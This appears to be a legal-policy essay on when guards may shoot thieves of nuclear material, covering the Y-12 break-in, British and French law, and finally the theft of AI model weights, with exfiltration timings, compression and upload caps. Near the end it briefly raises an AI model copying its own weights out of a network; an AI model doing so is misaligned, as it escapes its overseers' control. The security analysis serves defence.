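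The second guard to arrive was the first to draw a gun, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *How an 82 year old exposed security lapses at nuclear facilities*. Guards cuffed Rice's hands and ankles and made her sit on the ground for hours, though she called them "gentlemen". When the security chief came, he first asked whether there were any others. The site went into lockdown, tactical teams and armored vehicles deployed, and guards searched for more intruders.

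### What happened to the guard and the contractors

For about two days, Garland was treated as a hero. He told Jacobson (2014), in *Guard Fired in Y-12 Break-in Seeking Job Back*, that his bosses patted him on the back and one suggested he might deserve a commendation. On August 10, his employer, the guard contractor WSI-Oak Ridge, fired him. In the dismissal document, which POGO obtained and quoted in *Break-In Reveals "Ineptitude" at Nuke Facility, Probe Finds*, the company accused him of "blatant disregard for the seriousness of the situation" and of failing to take immediate control of the intruders.

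Garland had been earning about $85,000 a year with overtime. He lost his health insurance within days, the bank later foreclosed on his house, and by the following spring he was guarding a county jail for $24,000 a year. His union took the case to arbitration, where he argued that he had stopped and detained the activists without anyone getting hurt. ExchangeMonitor's *Fired Y-12 Guard Loses Final Appeal for Reinstatement* (2014) reported that he lost his last appeal in August 2014.

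Daniel Poneman, the deputy energy secretary, listed the other penalties in the House Committee on Armed Services' *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013). Five members of the guard force had lost their jobs, been demoted or been suspended without pay. The six top leaders at the two contractors had retired or lost their posts at the plant. WSI-Oak Ridge later lost its contract, and Babcock & Wilcox Y-12, which ran the plant, lost $12.2 million of its fee. The plant closed for 15 days, and the changes to its security cost at least $15 million. Several members of Congress still complained, with good reason, that the lowest-ranking person involved had received the heaviest individual punishment.

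### The failure to detect the intruders

Inspector General Gregory Friedman found failures at almost every level. Important equipment had been out of order for months, and the contractors and their federal overseers knew about the backlog of repairs. Guards heard the hammering and assumed it came from maintenance workers. Friedman told Congress that the guards had become somewhat numb to the frequent false alarms. Reports to headquarters still rated the plant's security highly. The Energy Department's internal review, described in ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014), blamed weak oversight and pressure to cut costs.

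The security writer Schneier (2015), in *Human and Technology Failures in Nuclear Facilities*, took the break-in as evidence against American reliance on cameras and sensors, where some other countries rely more on armed guards. That explains part of the failure, but one working camera showed the intruders and the guard operating it missed them, so more guards of the same kind might not have helped much. The break-in also revived the 1970s question of whether federal officers should replace private guards, and Friedman thought it was time to reconsider it.

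Nearly all of this happened before Garland arrived, and most of it involved other people. Whether the plant should have noticed the activists sooner and whether anyone should have shot them are separate questions, but Congress tended to conflate them. At a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing, printed as *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), Representative Michael Burgess recalled an impressive exercise he had watched at the Los Alamos laboratory and asked why Y-12 had used none of that force on people who had come through four fences. The four cut fences are mainly evidence that the alarms and patrols failed. They also show that the three activists were determined to get in, but not what they meant to do there.

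### The sabotage convictions

Prosecutors first charged the three with trespassing, a misdemeanor, and with damaging government property. When the activists refused to plead guilty, the government replaced the trespassing charge with sabotage, which carries up to 20 years in prison. A jury convicted them of sabotage and property damage in May 2013. The judge sentenced Walli and Boertje-Obed to 62 months and Rice to 35.

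Two years later, in *USA v. Megan Rice* (2015), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed the sabotage convictions by two votes to one. The sabotage law requires that the defendant damage national-defense premises with intent to injure, interfere with or obstruct the national defense. The activists admitted the damage, which came to about $8,000, so the appeal was about their intent.

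Judge Raymond Kethledge, writing for the majority, held that the government could prove intent by showing either that the activists consciously wanted to interfere with the national defense or that they knew their actions were practically certain to do so. He defined the national defense as the country's capacity to wage war and defend itself against attack. The prosecutors therefore had to connect the break-in to some loss of military capacity, and cut fences and a late delivery were not enough.

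The government could not do that by pointing to the shutdown. Y-12 makes parts for weapons but houses none, and the government did not try to show that closing it for even a week would affect the arsenal. The activists had not diverted the guards from defending the country either, because responding to intruders is the guards' job. Kethledge added that even shooting all three activists would not have affected the national defense.

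The prosecutors also quoted the activists. Rice had said that she went to Y-12 to "begin the work of disarmament", and disarmament would certainly interfere with the national defense. Kethledge replied that this confused motive with intent. When T. E. Lawrence shot a wounded comrade, he intended to kill him, but his motive was to spare him torture by the enemy. The activists hoped that protest would one day lead to disarmament, but they intended to use the paint and banners to protest. According to PeaceVoice, Kethledge had asked the prosecutor during oral argument whether the activists had interfered with the country's defense "with a loaf of bread", one of the things they had carried in.

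The court left the property convictions in place, and the three went free later that month after about two years in prison. The court also accepted that someone could commit sabotage at Y-12, for example by blowing up a building used to make weapon components, which would delay the replacement of weapons.

The decision is a limited guide to what a guard may do. The judges ruled with a full trial record and almost three years of hindsight, whereas Garland had a few minutes. "Sabotage" may also have a different meaning in the Energy Department's shooting rule than in criminal law. Someone who blew open the store to scatter uranium over Oak Ridge might not weaken the arsenal, but a guard could surely treat the attack as sabotage of nuclear material.

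### Whether Garland was right not to shoot

Section 1047.7 did not permit Garland to shoot, and doing so would very probably have violated the Constitution too. Nobody had entered the building or touched any uranium when he arrived, so there was no theft to stop. Chipping at the outside wall damaged the building, but a household hammer could not have reached the material inside. The three activists had put up no resistance and were following his orders, so he had no grounds for self-defense and did not face the extreme necessity that the rule requires for every shot.

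His critics reply that he was lucky, because he could not have known who the three were. Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that runs Y-12, faulted him for making assumptions about their intent. Three elderly people singing hymns at one wall could have been a diversion to draw guards away from another. Stockton and Dennett, who defended Garland and called him brave, thought real terrorists would probably have killed him at once.

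The site next called for help, locked everything down and searched for other intruders, which made sense because the break-in could have been a diversion. That possibility was still a poor reason to shoot the intruders the guards had found. If a second team had been breaking in on the far side of the building, killing Rice would not have slowed it, and the shooting might have drawn even more guards to the wrong place.

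The backpacks are a better argument because they could have held explosives. Garland risked his own life, and perhaps the building, by letting the activists reach into them. The activists took out a Bible, among other things. If he had told them to leave the bags alone and one of them had reached in anyway, he would have had a much stronger reason to fear a bomb, but he would still have had to decide whether an old woman was reaching for a detonator or something harmless.

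The guard took a risk by not shooting, but he had good evidence that the intruders were protesters. The slogans and blood on the wall were standard Plowshares practice, and he had seen protesters like these at Rocky Flats. The activists had also walked up and surrendered. Attackers who had reached the wall unnoticed would probably not have spent those minutes painting it. All of this could have been staged, but he had to act on the evidence he had.

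So Garland was right to hold his fire. Whether he should have drawn his gun is a harder question. Drawing it would not have been deadly force, and it would have given him more control if he had misjudged the three intruders. But a lone officer pointing a pistol at three people in the dark can easily shoot someone who stumbles. The Inspector General criticized him for leaving the gun holstered and for not securing the area, but did not suggest that he should have fired. The most serious of these criticisms may be that he left his weapon within reach, because if one of the intruders had grabbed it, the next guards to arrive might have had to kill someone.

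The department's 2026 order requires a site's rules of engagement to take hostile intent into account. A guard in Garland's position could now more easily argue that judging intruders' intent is part of the job.

### Missile silos and submarine bases

Military guards have shown the same restraint, sometimes with more reason to worry. The Sixth Circuit compared the Y-12 intrusion with two protests at Minuteman missile silos. In 1984 Carl Kabat and others took a rented jackhammer to the concrete lid of a silo in Missouri, and Kabat testified that they were trying to make the missile unusable. That comes much closer to sabotage than anything the activists did at Y-12. The Defense Department's current rule would let guards use deadly force to stop such an act if nothing less would work. Lesser measures were enough in this case, and Kabat went to prison.

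In 2002 three nuns, including Ardeth Platte, got onto the lid of a Colorado silo that held a live nuclear missile. They were holding black bags, which the military police thought might contain explosives. This was a harder test than Garland's because these guards, unlike him, suspected a bomb, and it would have been right above the missile. They arrested the nuns without firing.

In November 2009, five activists, two of them in their eighties, cut through two fences at the Kitsap-Bangor submarine base in Washington State and reached bunkers that held nuclear weapons, according to AlterNet's *federal govt wants nuclear industry be one big secret* (2013). By the activists' account, Marines forced them face down on the ground, handcuffed them and hooded them. The Marines were much rougher than Garland, but they did not shoot. One of the five, Sister Anne Montgomery, later put Rice in touch with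 Boertje-Obed.

Kings Bay, in Georgia, is the home port of the Navy's Atlantic fleet of nuclear-missile submarines. Seven Plowshares activists broke in on the night of April 4, 2018, the fiftieth anniversary of Martin Luther King's assassination. Some poured blood, hung banners and hammered on a display of model missiles. Three others went to the area around the weapons bunkers, where signs warned of deadly force. Guards arrested all seven, again without shooting anyone.

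The Defense Department's rule would not have justified shooting the activists at Kings Bay, because a model missile is not a vital asset and standing near a bunker is neither theft nor sabotage. A jury convicted the seven in 2019 of conspiracy, trespass and destroying property, and the longest sentence was 33 months. Prosecutors did not charge them with sabotage. The Sixth Circuit's decision may have discouraged that charge, although it did not bind courts in Georgia.

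More recent activists have sometimes escaped before guards could confront them, as members of Palestine Action did in June 2025 after damaging two military aircraft at a British airbase.

### Why late detection made restraint easier

American rules allow guards to shoot in some circumstances but do not require it, and these guards all used that discretion well. But the activists also made restraint easy. Plowshares members want to be arrested, so they stand still, sing, and explain themselves to whoever arrives. The man whom Energy Department officers shot in Nevada in 2019 did none of this. A real thief would try to get away, and these cases don't show what a guard would do about someone running off with uranium.

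Timing also mattered, at least at Y-12. By the time Garland saw the activists, they had finished covering the wall behind them in biblical slogans, and their ages were plain to see. Poneman told Congress that if the system had worked, guards would have arrived within one or two minutes of the first alarm at the inner fences. They would have found three figures with bolt cutters and backpacks heading for the country's main store of bomb-grade uranium, who had not yet put up banners or written on the wall.

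More alarmingly, Friedman told the same hearing that sharpshooters on the site's guard force had testified that, with a clear view of the trespassers, they might have tried to "take them out". It is impossible to know whether they would have done so, and people do talk tougher after an embarrassment. Shooting would have been hard to defend. Cutting an inner fence is strong evidence of a serious purpose, but it is not yet theft or sabotage of the uranium, and the guards could first have tried lesser means, such as a loudspeaker or the patrol two minutes away. Shooting would have been easier to justify if the three had ignored orders and carried what looked like explosives up to the wall.

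Earlier detection would have given the guards more time and distance to try something milder, but it would also have endangered the activists, because the guards would have had much less evidence that they were harmless. Rice believed that Garland had saved her life by not escalating. He may have, but the broken equipment may also have saved her by keeping anyone with a rifle from noticing her sooner.

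The plant repaired its cameras soon after the break-in and added patrols, so anyone who tried the same thing again would probably meet a guard earlier. A staff member from Congress's audit office seems to have understood this. After one of the hearings, he told Rice that he appreciated what she had done but asked her not to do it again because he didn't want her to get hurt.

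## Armed protection of nuclear material outside the United States

Sellafield, on the northwest coast of England, holds about 140 metric tons of plutonium, the largest civilian stock in the world. Armed police guard it around the clock, but no British law gives them a special rule on deadly force like the Energy Department's. An officer who shot someone for stealing plutonium there would have to rely on the general law on the use of force, which also applies to private citizens. France has a special rule, but only for military sites, and it is broader in some ways than the American rules.

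### The Civil Nuclear Constabulary

The force at Sellafield began as the in-house police of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Britain's nuclear program. The authority nominated its own special constables under a 1954 law, according to the *Energy Act 2004 Explanatory Notes*. In 1976, amid concern about terrorism, Parliament let these officers carry guns without individual firearms certificates and go wherever in Great Britain their work required. Less than two years earlier, the US Atomic Energy Commission had responded to much the same fear by writing its permission to shoot nuclear thieves. Unlike that permission, the 1976 law did not address when officers could fire.

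The *Energy Act 2004* turned the force into the Civil Nuclear Constabulary. Police Professional's *Civil Nuclear Constabulary replaces UKAEA police* reported that it kept its role and its staff of 650 when it started work in April 2005, but answered to an independent police authority for the first time. Its officers have police powers at civil nuclear sites, within five kilometers of them, and wherever they are escorting nuclear material. They can also pursue a thief of nuclear material anywhere in Great Britain. The armed guards at British civil nuclear sites have long been police officers, while Americans argued throughout the 1970s over whether company guards or federal officers should protect plutonium.

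The *Annual Business Plan 2026/27* (2026) of Britain's Civil Nuclear Constabulary gives the force's nuclear mission as "Deter Defend Deny Recover". Officers try to discourage attackers, keep them away from nuclear material, and get back any they seize. In 2025/26, the force's Strategic Escort Group sailed with a shipment of nuclear material from France to Japan.

The Energy Act 2023 allowed the Civil Nuclear Constabulary to protect non-nuclear infrastructure. In April 2025 it took over guarding four such sites, including the gas terminals at Bacton, Easington and St Fergus, and it has also worked on British-flagged ferries across the English Channel. The same law on shooting applies at Bacton as at Sellafield, since both are in England. An officer would find it much harder to justify shooting a gas thief than a plutonium thief, but only because gas is less dangerous to other people. In the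 United States, the Energy Department wrote separate rules for the two kinds of property it guards, with stricter limits on deadly force for crude oil than for plutonium.

### Reasonable force and Article 2

In England and Wales, section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967 lets anyone use force that is "reasonable in the circumstances" to prevent a crime or make a lawful arrest. It does not mention deadly force, property or nuclear material. If an English officer shot a thief, a jury might have to decide whether the shot was reasonable, given what the officer honestly believed was happening. Scotland, where the constabulary guards Dounreay and Torness, relies on judge-made law instead of section 3.

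The European Convention on Human Rights sets a stricter limit. Under Article 2, force that kills someone must be "absolutely necessary" for one of three purposes: defending a person from unlawful violence, making a lawful arrest or preventing a lawfully detained person from escaping, or putting down a riot or insurrection. Protecting property is not one of these purposes. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires British police to comply with the convention, and people can take their cases to the European Court of Human Rights.

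In Nachova v. Bulgaria (2005), the Strasbourg court largely ruled out using the arrest clause to justify shooting a thief who will not stop. Military police had shot dead two unarmed conscripts who had escaped from detention. The court held that officers may not shoot a fugitive whom they know to be harmless and do not suspect of a violent offense, even if he gets away as a result. This is close to the American rule in Garner.

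An officer at Sellafield who shot an unarmed employee leaving with a can of plutonium would therefore have to argue that he was defending the people the plutonium might kill. American officials have already made that argument for their guards, but the British officer would have to make it himself, probably at an inquest and perhaps at a criminal trial.

### McCann v. United Kingdom

*McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the leading European case on this kind of argument, concerned a suspected bomb that turned out not to be there. Early in 1988 the authorities learned that the Provisional IRA, which was fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, was planning an attack in Gibraltar. According to the judgment, the target appeared to be the area where soldiers of the Royal Anglian Regiment usually assembled.

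On March 6, three IRA members, Daniel McCann, Mairead Farrell and Sean Savage, entered Gibraltar, and Savage left a car near the assembly area. Commanders had told soldiers from the Special Air Service (SAS), an elite army unit, to expect a car bomb that the suspects could set off by pressing a button. When the soldiers closed in, they saw movements they took for attempts to press the button, and shot all three dead. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and the car contained no bomb. Police later found the explosives in another car, in Spain.

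The British government argued that the authorities would have been "reckless" to assume that the suspects might not detonate the bomb if challenged. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the court did, found no violation, by eleven votes to six. Tan (1995) reported in *Killing of IRA suspects breached right to life* that the court disagreed in September 1995, by ten votes to nine.

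The judges blamed the planning rather than the soldiers, who honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to fire to save lives. The authorities could have stopped the suspects at the border but let them in, and they did not allow enough for the chance that their intelligence was wrong. They then passed on their guesses as near certainties to soldiers trained to keep shooting until a suspect was dead. The nine dissenting judges thought the majority relied too much on hindsight. Michael Heseltine, Britain's deputy prime minister, said in a radio interview that "we shall do nothing", according to Amnesty International, which called for an independent review.

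An officer who shot a man carrying an empty plutonium can would have a good defense under McCann if he had solid reasons to think it was full. The state might still lose, because the court would also ask how the man had got so far. A manager who had left a gate broken for a year would be in much the same position as the officials in McCann who let the suspects cross the border.

British police made a similar mistake in July 2005, when officers shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, on an Underground train because they thought he was a suicide bomber. Two weeks earlier, suicide bombers had killed 52 people in London. Prosecutors did not charge any individual officer, but a jury convicted the police force of breaking health and safety law. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the decision not to prosecute the officers, and accepted that British law could judge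 them by what they honestly believed.

Neither case settles what an officer may do about a theft of plutonium. The soldiers in Gibraltar thought the bomb was finished and might go off within seconds, while a plutonium thief might need months to build one. A court would probably accept that shooting the thief was the last chance to save anyone if he could plausibly have got the plutonium to a bomb-maker, but less readily if he seemed to be a disgruntled employee making a point. Scattering the plutonium would take much less time than building a bomb, but would probably kill far fewer people.

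### British nuclear weapons and Brize Norton

The armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police, rather than the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, guard British nuclear weapons. The best-known public warning about shooting intruders came in November 1983, when the first American cruise missiles were about to arrive at Greenham Common airbase. Michael Heseltine, then defense secretary, refused to assure Parliament that guards would never shoot protesters who got near the missile bunkers. Women from the peace camp outside kept cutting the fence and getting in for years, and the guards did not shoot any of them.

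Heseltine's warning could not give soldiers a right to shoot. Soldiers on guard in Britain are subject to the ordinary law of homicide, as the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, confirmed in R v Clegg (1995). Lee Clegg, a paratrooper at a Belfast checkpoint, had fired at a stolen car and killed a passenger, Karen Reilly. The trial judge found that he fired the fatal shot after the car had passed and the danger was over. The Law Lords held that a soldier who kills with excessive force in self-defense is guilty of murder, like anyone else. Clegg was eventually cleared on new evidence, but the rule still applies. The ministry does not normally publish its detailed orders for guarding nuclear weapons, but those orders cannot change the law.

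The break-in at RAF Brize Norton in June 2025 shows that people in Britain can disagree about what counts as "sabotage." Two members of the protest group Palestine Action crossed the airbase on scooters and sprayed red paint on military aircraft. Tamsut (2025), in *Four arrested over pro-Palestine vandalism at UK air base*, reported four arrests a week later. In Parliament, the opposition's defense spokesman, James Cartlidge, objected to calling it vandalism. "This was sabotage," he said, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK ramps up security at RAF bases*, and demanded to know how the intruders had crossed so much of the base.

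A guard who caught them spraying could have tackled them, but he could have shot them only if they were endangering someone's life. They almost certainly were not, because they were damaging parked aircraft. The US Defense Department's rule would probably not have let a guard shoot them either, because a parked tanker plane is unlikely to be in one of its protected categories.

### France's highly sensitive defense zones

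French law states the ordinary rule more bluntly than British law does. Under article 122-5 of the Penal Code, a person may defend property by any strictly necessary and proportionate act except intentional homicide. The État-major des armées' *Directive interarmées sur l'emploi de la force* (2010) repeats this rule for soldiers on duty inside France. A soldier who catches a thief in the act may arrest him, using force in proportion to the thief's resistance, but should let him run if a chase would be too dangerous, for example in a dense crowd. A soldier may not arrest someone for graffiti that does only slight damage.

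Article L.4123-12 of the French Defense Code makes an exception for "highly sensitive" defense zones. It dates from a 2005 law on the status of military personnel. These zones contain military property whose loss or destruction could cause very serious harm to the population or would put the vital interests of national defense at stake. A soldier who has given warnings is not criminally responsible for using the armed force absolutely necessary to prevent or stop any intrusion into such a zone. The base for France's nuclear-missile submarines at Île Longue, in Brittany, is an obvious candidate.

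An intruder who has crossed the fence of a French military zone and is walking toward the missile bunkers comes within the exception, even if he has not stolen or sabotaged anything. The same man would not come within it on an American base. The sharpshooters at Y-12 who testified that they might have fired on Megan Rice and her companions would have had a better legal argument if Y-12 had been a French military zone.

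The French definition of the property is also looser. An American asset is vital only if it matters both to a defense mission and to people's lives, while in France the risk of either very serious harm to the population or a threat to vital defense interests is enough. A French zone could therefore qualify for its strategic value alone, which the Defense Department no longer accepts as sufficient. The French rule is stricter about warnings, which the American rules require only when circumstances permit.

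Parts of this exception are hard to reconcile with Article 2, which binds France as well as Britain. Stopping an intrusion is not one of the three permitted purposes. If a soldier shot an armed man running toward a nuclear warhead, France could argue that the soldier was defending people. That argument would be much weaker if the intruder were an unarmed protester, or if the zone held something strategically important but harmless to the public. French judges could use the words "absolutely necessary", which come from Article 2, to read the exception narrowly. The Strasbourg court does not appear to have ruled on a shooting in one of these zones.

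In 2018, Parliament amended the part of the article that protects soldiers on operations abroad so that it expressly includes digital operations. The amendment did not change the rule on intrusions. An Assemblée nationale committee report on that year's military planning bill lists it in the chapter on cyber defense.

The exception covers only soldiers guarding military property, so it doesn't reach a civilian plant such as La Hague, in Normandy, where France extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Special units of gendarmes, military police with civilian duties, guard French nuclear power stations. Under article L.435-1 of the Internal Security Code, in force since 2017, gendarmes and police may fire after two spoken warnings if they cannot otherwise defend the place they occupy. The force must be absolutely necessary and strictly proportionate. Because the rule is about defending places,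 it could help a gendarme facing an armed raid but is less useful against an employee who is already leaving with the plutonium.

French guards have also had to deal with protesters. In December 2011, Greenpeace activists climbed onto a reactor building at Nogent-sur-Seine, southeast of Paris. The plant's operator, EDF, said it had detected them and chosen not to use force. In response to a series of such intrusions, Parliament made it a specific offense in 2015 to enter a civilian nuclear site without permission, but did not give guards a new right to shoot intruders. The law sets longer sentences for intruders who come armed or in an organized gang.

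### United Nations and IAEA standards

The main international text on police shootings is the United Nations' 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials. Under Principle 9, police may fire at people in self-defense or to defend others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They may also fire to prevent "a particularly serious crime involving grave threat to life", or to arrest someone who presents such a danger or stop his escape. In every case, milder means must be insufficient. Principle 10 requires officers to identify themselves and give a clear warning, unless that would be too dangerous or clearly pointless.

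Stealing enough plutonium for a bomb could well be a particularly serious crime involving a grave threat to life under Principle 9, and the clause on such crimes, unlike the one on defending others, does not include the word "imminent". But the principle's last sentence sets a stricter test for deliberate killing, allowing police to do it only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime teaches that imminence is an integral part of this test, and gives the example of someone about to detonate a bomb.

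So an officer might be allowed to fire at a plutonium thief to stop him, but not with the aim of killing him unless the danger was imminent. That distinction is hard to apply in practice, because police generally aim at the center of the body, and an officer who does that knows the thief may well die. Firing at the tires of the thief's truck would fit the principles better, though it might not stop the truck.

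The principles are not a treaty, but Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* notes that many of their key norms are widely regarded as binding international law. The principles do not permit shooting someone over property that endangers nobody. Property exceptions like the American ones are compatible with them only if read as rules about danger to life.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear energy, publishes the main standard for protecting nuclear material. Its current recommendations, from 2011, call for guards at all hours and a response force able to stop thieves before they get away with Category I material. They encourage countries to arm the guards as far as national law permits, and to compensate with other measures if the guards are unarmed. They do not specify when a guard may shoot.

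The agency also grades material differently from the Energy Department. Its table counts plutonium by weight whether it is metal or oxide, and Category II begins above 500 grams instead of at 400. A can holding exactly 500 grams of plutonium metal is in Category II in the United States but Category III under the international table.

The recommendations are not binding. Many national regulators follow their spirit but not every word, according to *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear security nonprofit. The organization argued in a 2026 paper that threats and practices had changed a good deal since 2011. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material requires the countries that have joined it to protect their material and treat its theft as a crime, but lets them decide how much force their guards may use.

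### Doing without a written exception

A country can protect nuclear material with armed officers without allowing them to use deadly force solely to protect property, as Britain has done for decades with a very large stock of plutonium. Guards at private American plants have no such permission either. A gang determined enough to storm a plutonium store would probably bring guns or explosives, and guards could then use deadly force under the ordinary right to defend people.

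That record is limited evidence because no armed gang is publicly known to have tried to steal plutonium from Sellafield, so nobody knows how British officers or courts would handle a real attempt. Fences, vaults and a large armed force may also have deterred thieves regardless of the law on when officers may shoot.

The exception matters most when an unarmed insider is about to escape with the material. An American guard who knows the Energy Department's rule can fire once he is sure that nothing less will work. A British officer has to decide for himself whether the stolen plutonium endangers enough lives, soon enough, to justify shooting, and he knows that a jury may disagree. He might hesitate long enough to lose the plutonium. He might also notice that the man looks lost. An American guard is supposed to notice this too, but he has less legal reason to consider it.

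Britain could reduce the officer's difficulty without creating an exception. Site managers could tell officers in advance which stores hold material that could kill many people, and what thieves could do with it. An officer briefed this way would have much better grounds for an honest belief that lives were at stake. After McCann, the managers would also need to tell officers what they did not know.

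## Why copying changes the case for model weights

An officer who stops a thief at the gate of Sellafield keeps the plutonium on site, because the thief is carrying the material itself. Someone who steals model weights takes a copy, often remotely, and killing him after the copy has left doesn't recover it. But some thieves carry the weights out on a portable drive, and stopping them before anyone plugs it in can keep the weights from spreading, much as stopping a thief at the gate contains plutonium.

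### Weights and plutonium compared

| Question | Plutonium | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Does the theft remove the original? | Yes | No, unless the thief takes the only drive or server |
| Will the owner notice the loss? | Often, by weighing what is left | Only by catching the copying, or if the copy turns up elsewhere |
| Does recapture undo the theft? | Yes, if the police get all of it back | Not reliably, because the thief may have made more copies |
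| Must someone be on the spot? | Yes, someone has to carry it out | No |
| What else does the thief need? | A bomb design, high explosive, skilled people and time | Computing power and the model's architecture |

Stealing a can of plutonium leaves a gap on the shelf, although a plant's scales can miss the loss of several kilograms. Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so an inventory can't reveal the theft, and guards can't respond unless the owner notices the copying itself. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how attackers might steal these files, reports that most intrusions by the most capable hacking groups go undiscovered for years.

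Recapturing leaked weights is just as unreliable. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The examples were Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral. Once strangers had downloaded the files, no police force could have collected every copy.

The ability to copy weights is partly an argument for shooting. If a guard lets a thief escape with plutonium, the police might still recover it the next day. They might also recover a stolen drive containing model weights, but they couldn't be sure that no one had copied it.

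Preventing the theft of one copy of a model's weights protects the model only if every other copy is secure. A can of plutonium is worth guarding even if another site guards its own badly, because every can kept from thieves leaves a bomb-maker with less material. A popular AI model, however, may run in many data centers at once, and a thief needs only the worst-protected copy. RAND makes the same point about forgotten backups, which can defeat an otherwise comprehensive security system.

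A thief who steals model weights also needs less to use them than one who steals plutonium. RAND lists only two other requirements, the model's architecture and computing power. The architecture, which is the model's structure before training, is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from them. Holding a 2-terabyte model in memory takes 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which are expensive to buy but can be rented. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process, while the reported cost of training GPT-4 was $78 million. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in a chip's memory, also describes the marginal cost of reusing a stolen model as negligible. A thief could therefore start using a stolen model much sooner than he could build a bomb from stolen plutonium, though what he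 could do with the model depends on how dangerous it is.

### Transfer times

Weights are awkward to steal over a network because the files are so large. RAND estimated in 2024 that leading models already took up terabytes. A 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, so at two common ways of describing a connection, fast and very slow, the arithmetic is:

16 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

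16 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days

The owner can therefore make a half-hour theft take six months by limiting how fast data can leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models write, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however clever the attack. The limit works even if nobody notices the intruder.

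A thief may not need the whole file, however. Models often still work well when each number is stored much less precisely, and RAND advises owners to assume that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also treats compression as a serious help to thieves, and recommends strict upload limits as one of the simplest defenses. The difference it makes is large:

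| Outbound limit | Full file, 2 terabytes | Compressed tenfold, 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 19 days |
| 50 gigabytes per month | 40 months | 4 months |

The last row uses the limit RAND proposed for a completely isolated network at its highest security level. A model could become badly outdated in forty months, but perhaps not in four. Much lower limits are possible where hardly any data needs to leave. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that a model with 70 billion parameters, much smaller than the one in the table, would take more than three years to leak at 5 kilobits per second.

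The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. The second view is reasonable for a public chatbot with millions of users, which has to send out a lot of text. The limits are easier to justify for a model that a company uses only for its own research.

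None of these limits affects a portable drive. A pocket-sized drive can hold two terabytes, and writing that much at a gigabyte per second would take about 33 minutes.

### The SL5 draft and RAND's secure data centers

Security Level 5 (SL5) is RAND's name for protection that could plausibly defeat most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet achieve it. A nonprofit task force of engineers and security specialists has since begun writing a standard for it, and published a first draft in March 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to a billion dollars.

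Under the draft, the most sensitive models stay in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks that each occupy a single building. The enclaves sit inside a larger network with no internet connection. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, so that stealing the weights would take impractically long even if every other defense failed. Thiergart and colleagues list the figure for the cap as an open question. They also note that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output its owner needs.

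A company that wants to move more data than the cap allows must carry it on encrypted physical media. The draft therefore creates a new target, a person traveling with a drive that may hold the weights.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for buildings that run finished models rather than train them. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. RAND now thinks companies and governments could build such centers with proven technology. Because the centers would have limited connectivity, fixed software and very restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not general use.

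Comer and Young (2026) take a similar approach in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides from the previous spring. They chose a center with no networking, restricted physical inputs and as few people on site as possible. Fewer staff means fewer possible insiders, and anyone leaving with equipment would be conspicuous, but there may also be fewer people around to stop them.

### A remote intruder

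If a hacker in another country is copying a model's weights from a data center, guards cannot stop the theft by shooting, because the hacker is not there, but staff can stop it by cutting the network connection.

The staff have to disconnect the hacker quickly. After ten minutes, he already has 750 gigabytes, more than a third of the file. Some models consist of partly separate sub-networks, and RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities. If uploads were capped at 1 megabit per second, he would have only 75 megabytes after ten minutes, and the staff could take the rest of the week to find him.

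Isolation makes remote theft much harder but not impossible. One expert told RAND that Secret and Top Secret networks, which are supposed to be cut off from the internet, accidentally communicate with it about 300 times a year. An intruder might also have an accomplice who plugs a transmitter into an isolated machine. A guard who finds the accomplice should seize the transmitter or shut off the power. Either step would end the transfer without a shooting, but the transfer might well continue if the guard shot the accomplice and left the transmitter running.

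The thief may be the AI model itself. Thiergart and colleagues list models that try to copy themselves out of the network among the threats that a future version of the standard should address more directly. Guns cannot stop a model from copying itself, however likely or unlikely that threat is.

### An insider with a portable drive

An unarmed researcher who copies the weights onto a drive and heads for the parking lot looks much more like the employee with a can of plutonium. Insider theft of this kind is a realistic threat. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes sophisticated insiders among the likely attackers of the most advanced data centers. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

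Shooting the researcher could prevent the loss if the drive holds a usable copy and he has not sent or hidden another one. The guard will rarely know either. Radiation detectors can pick up plutonium, but a guard can't tell by looking at a drive whether it holds model weights. A guard would therefore find it hard to get the strong evidence that a sound exception requires.

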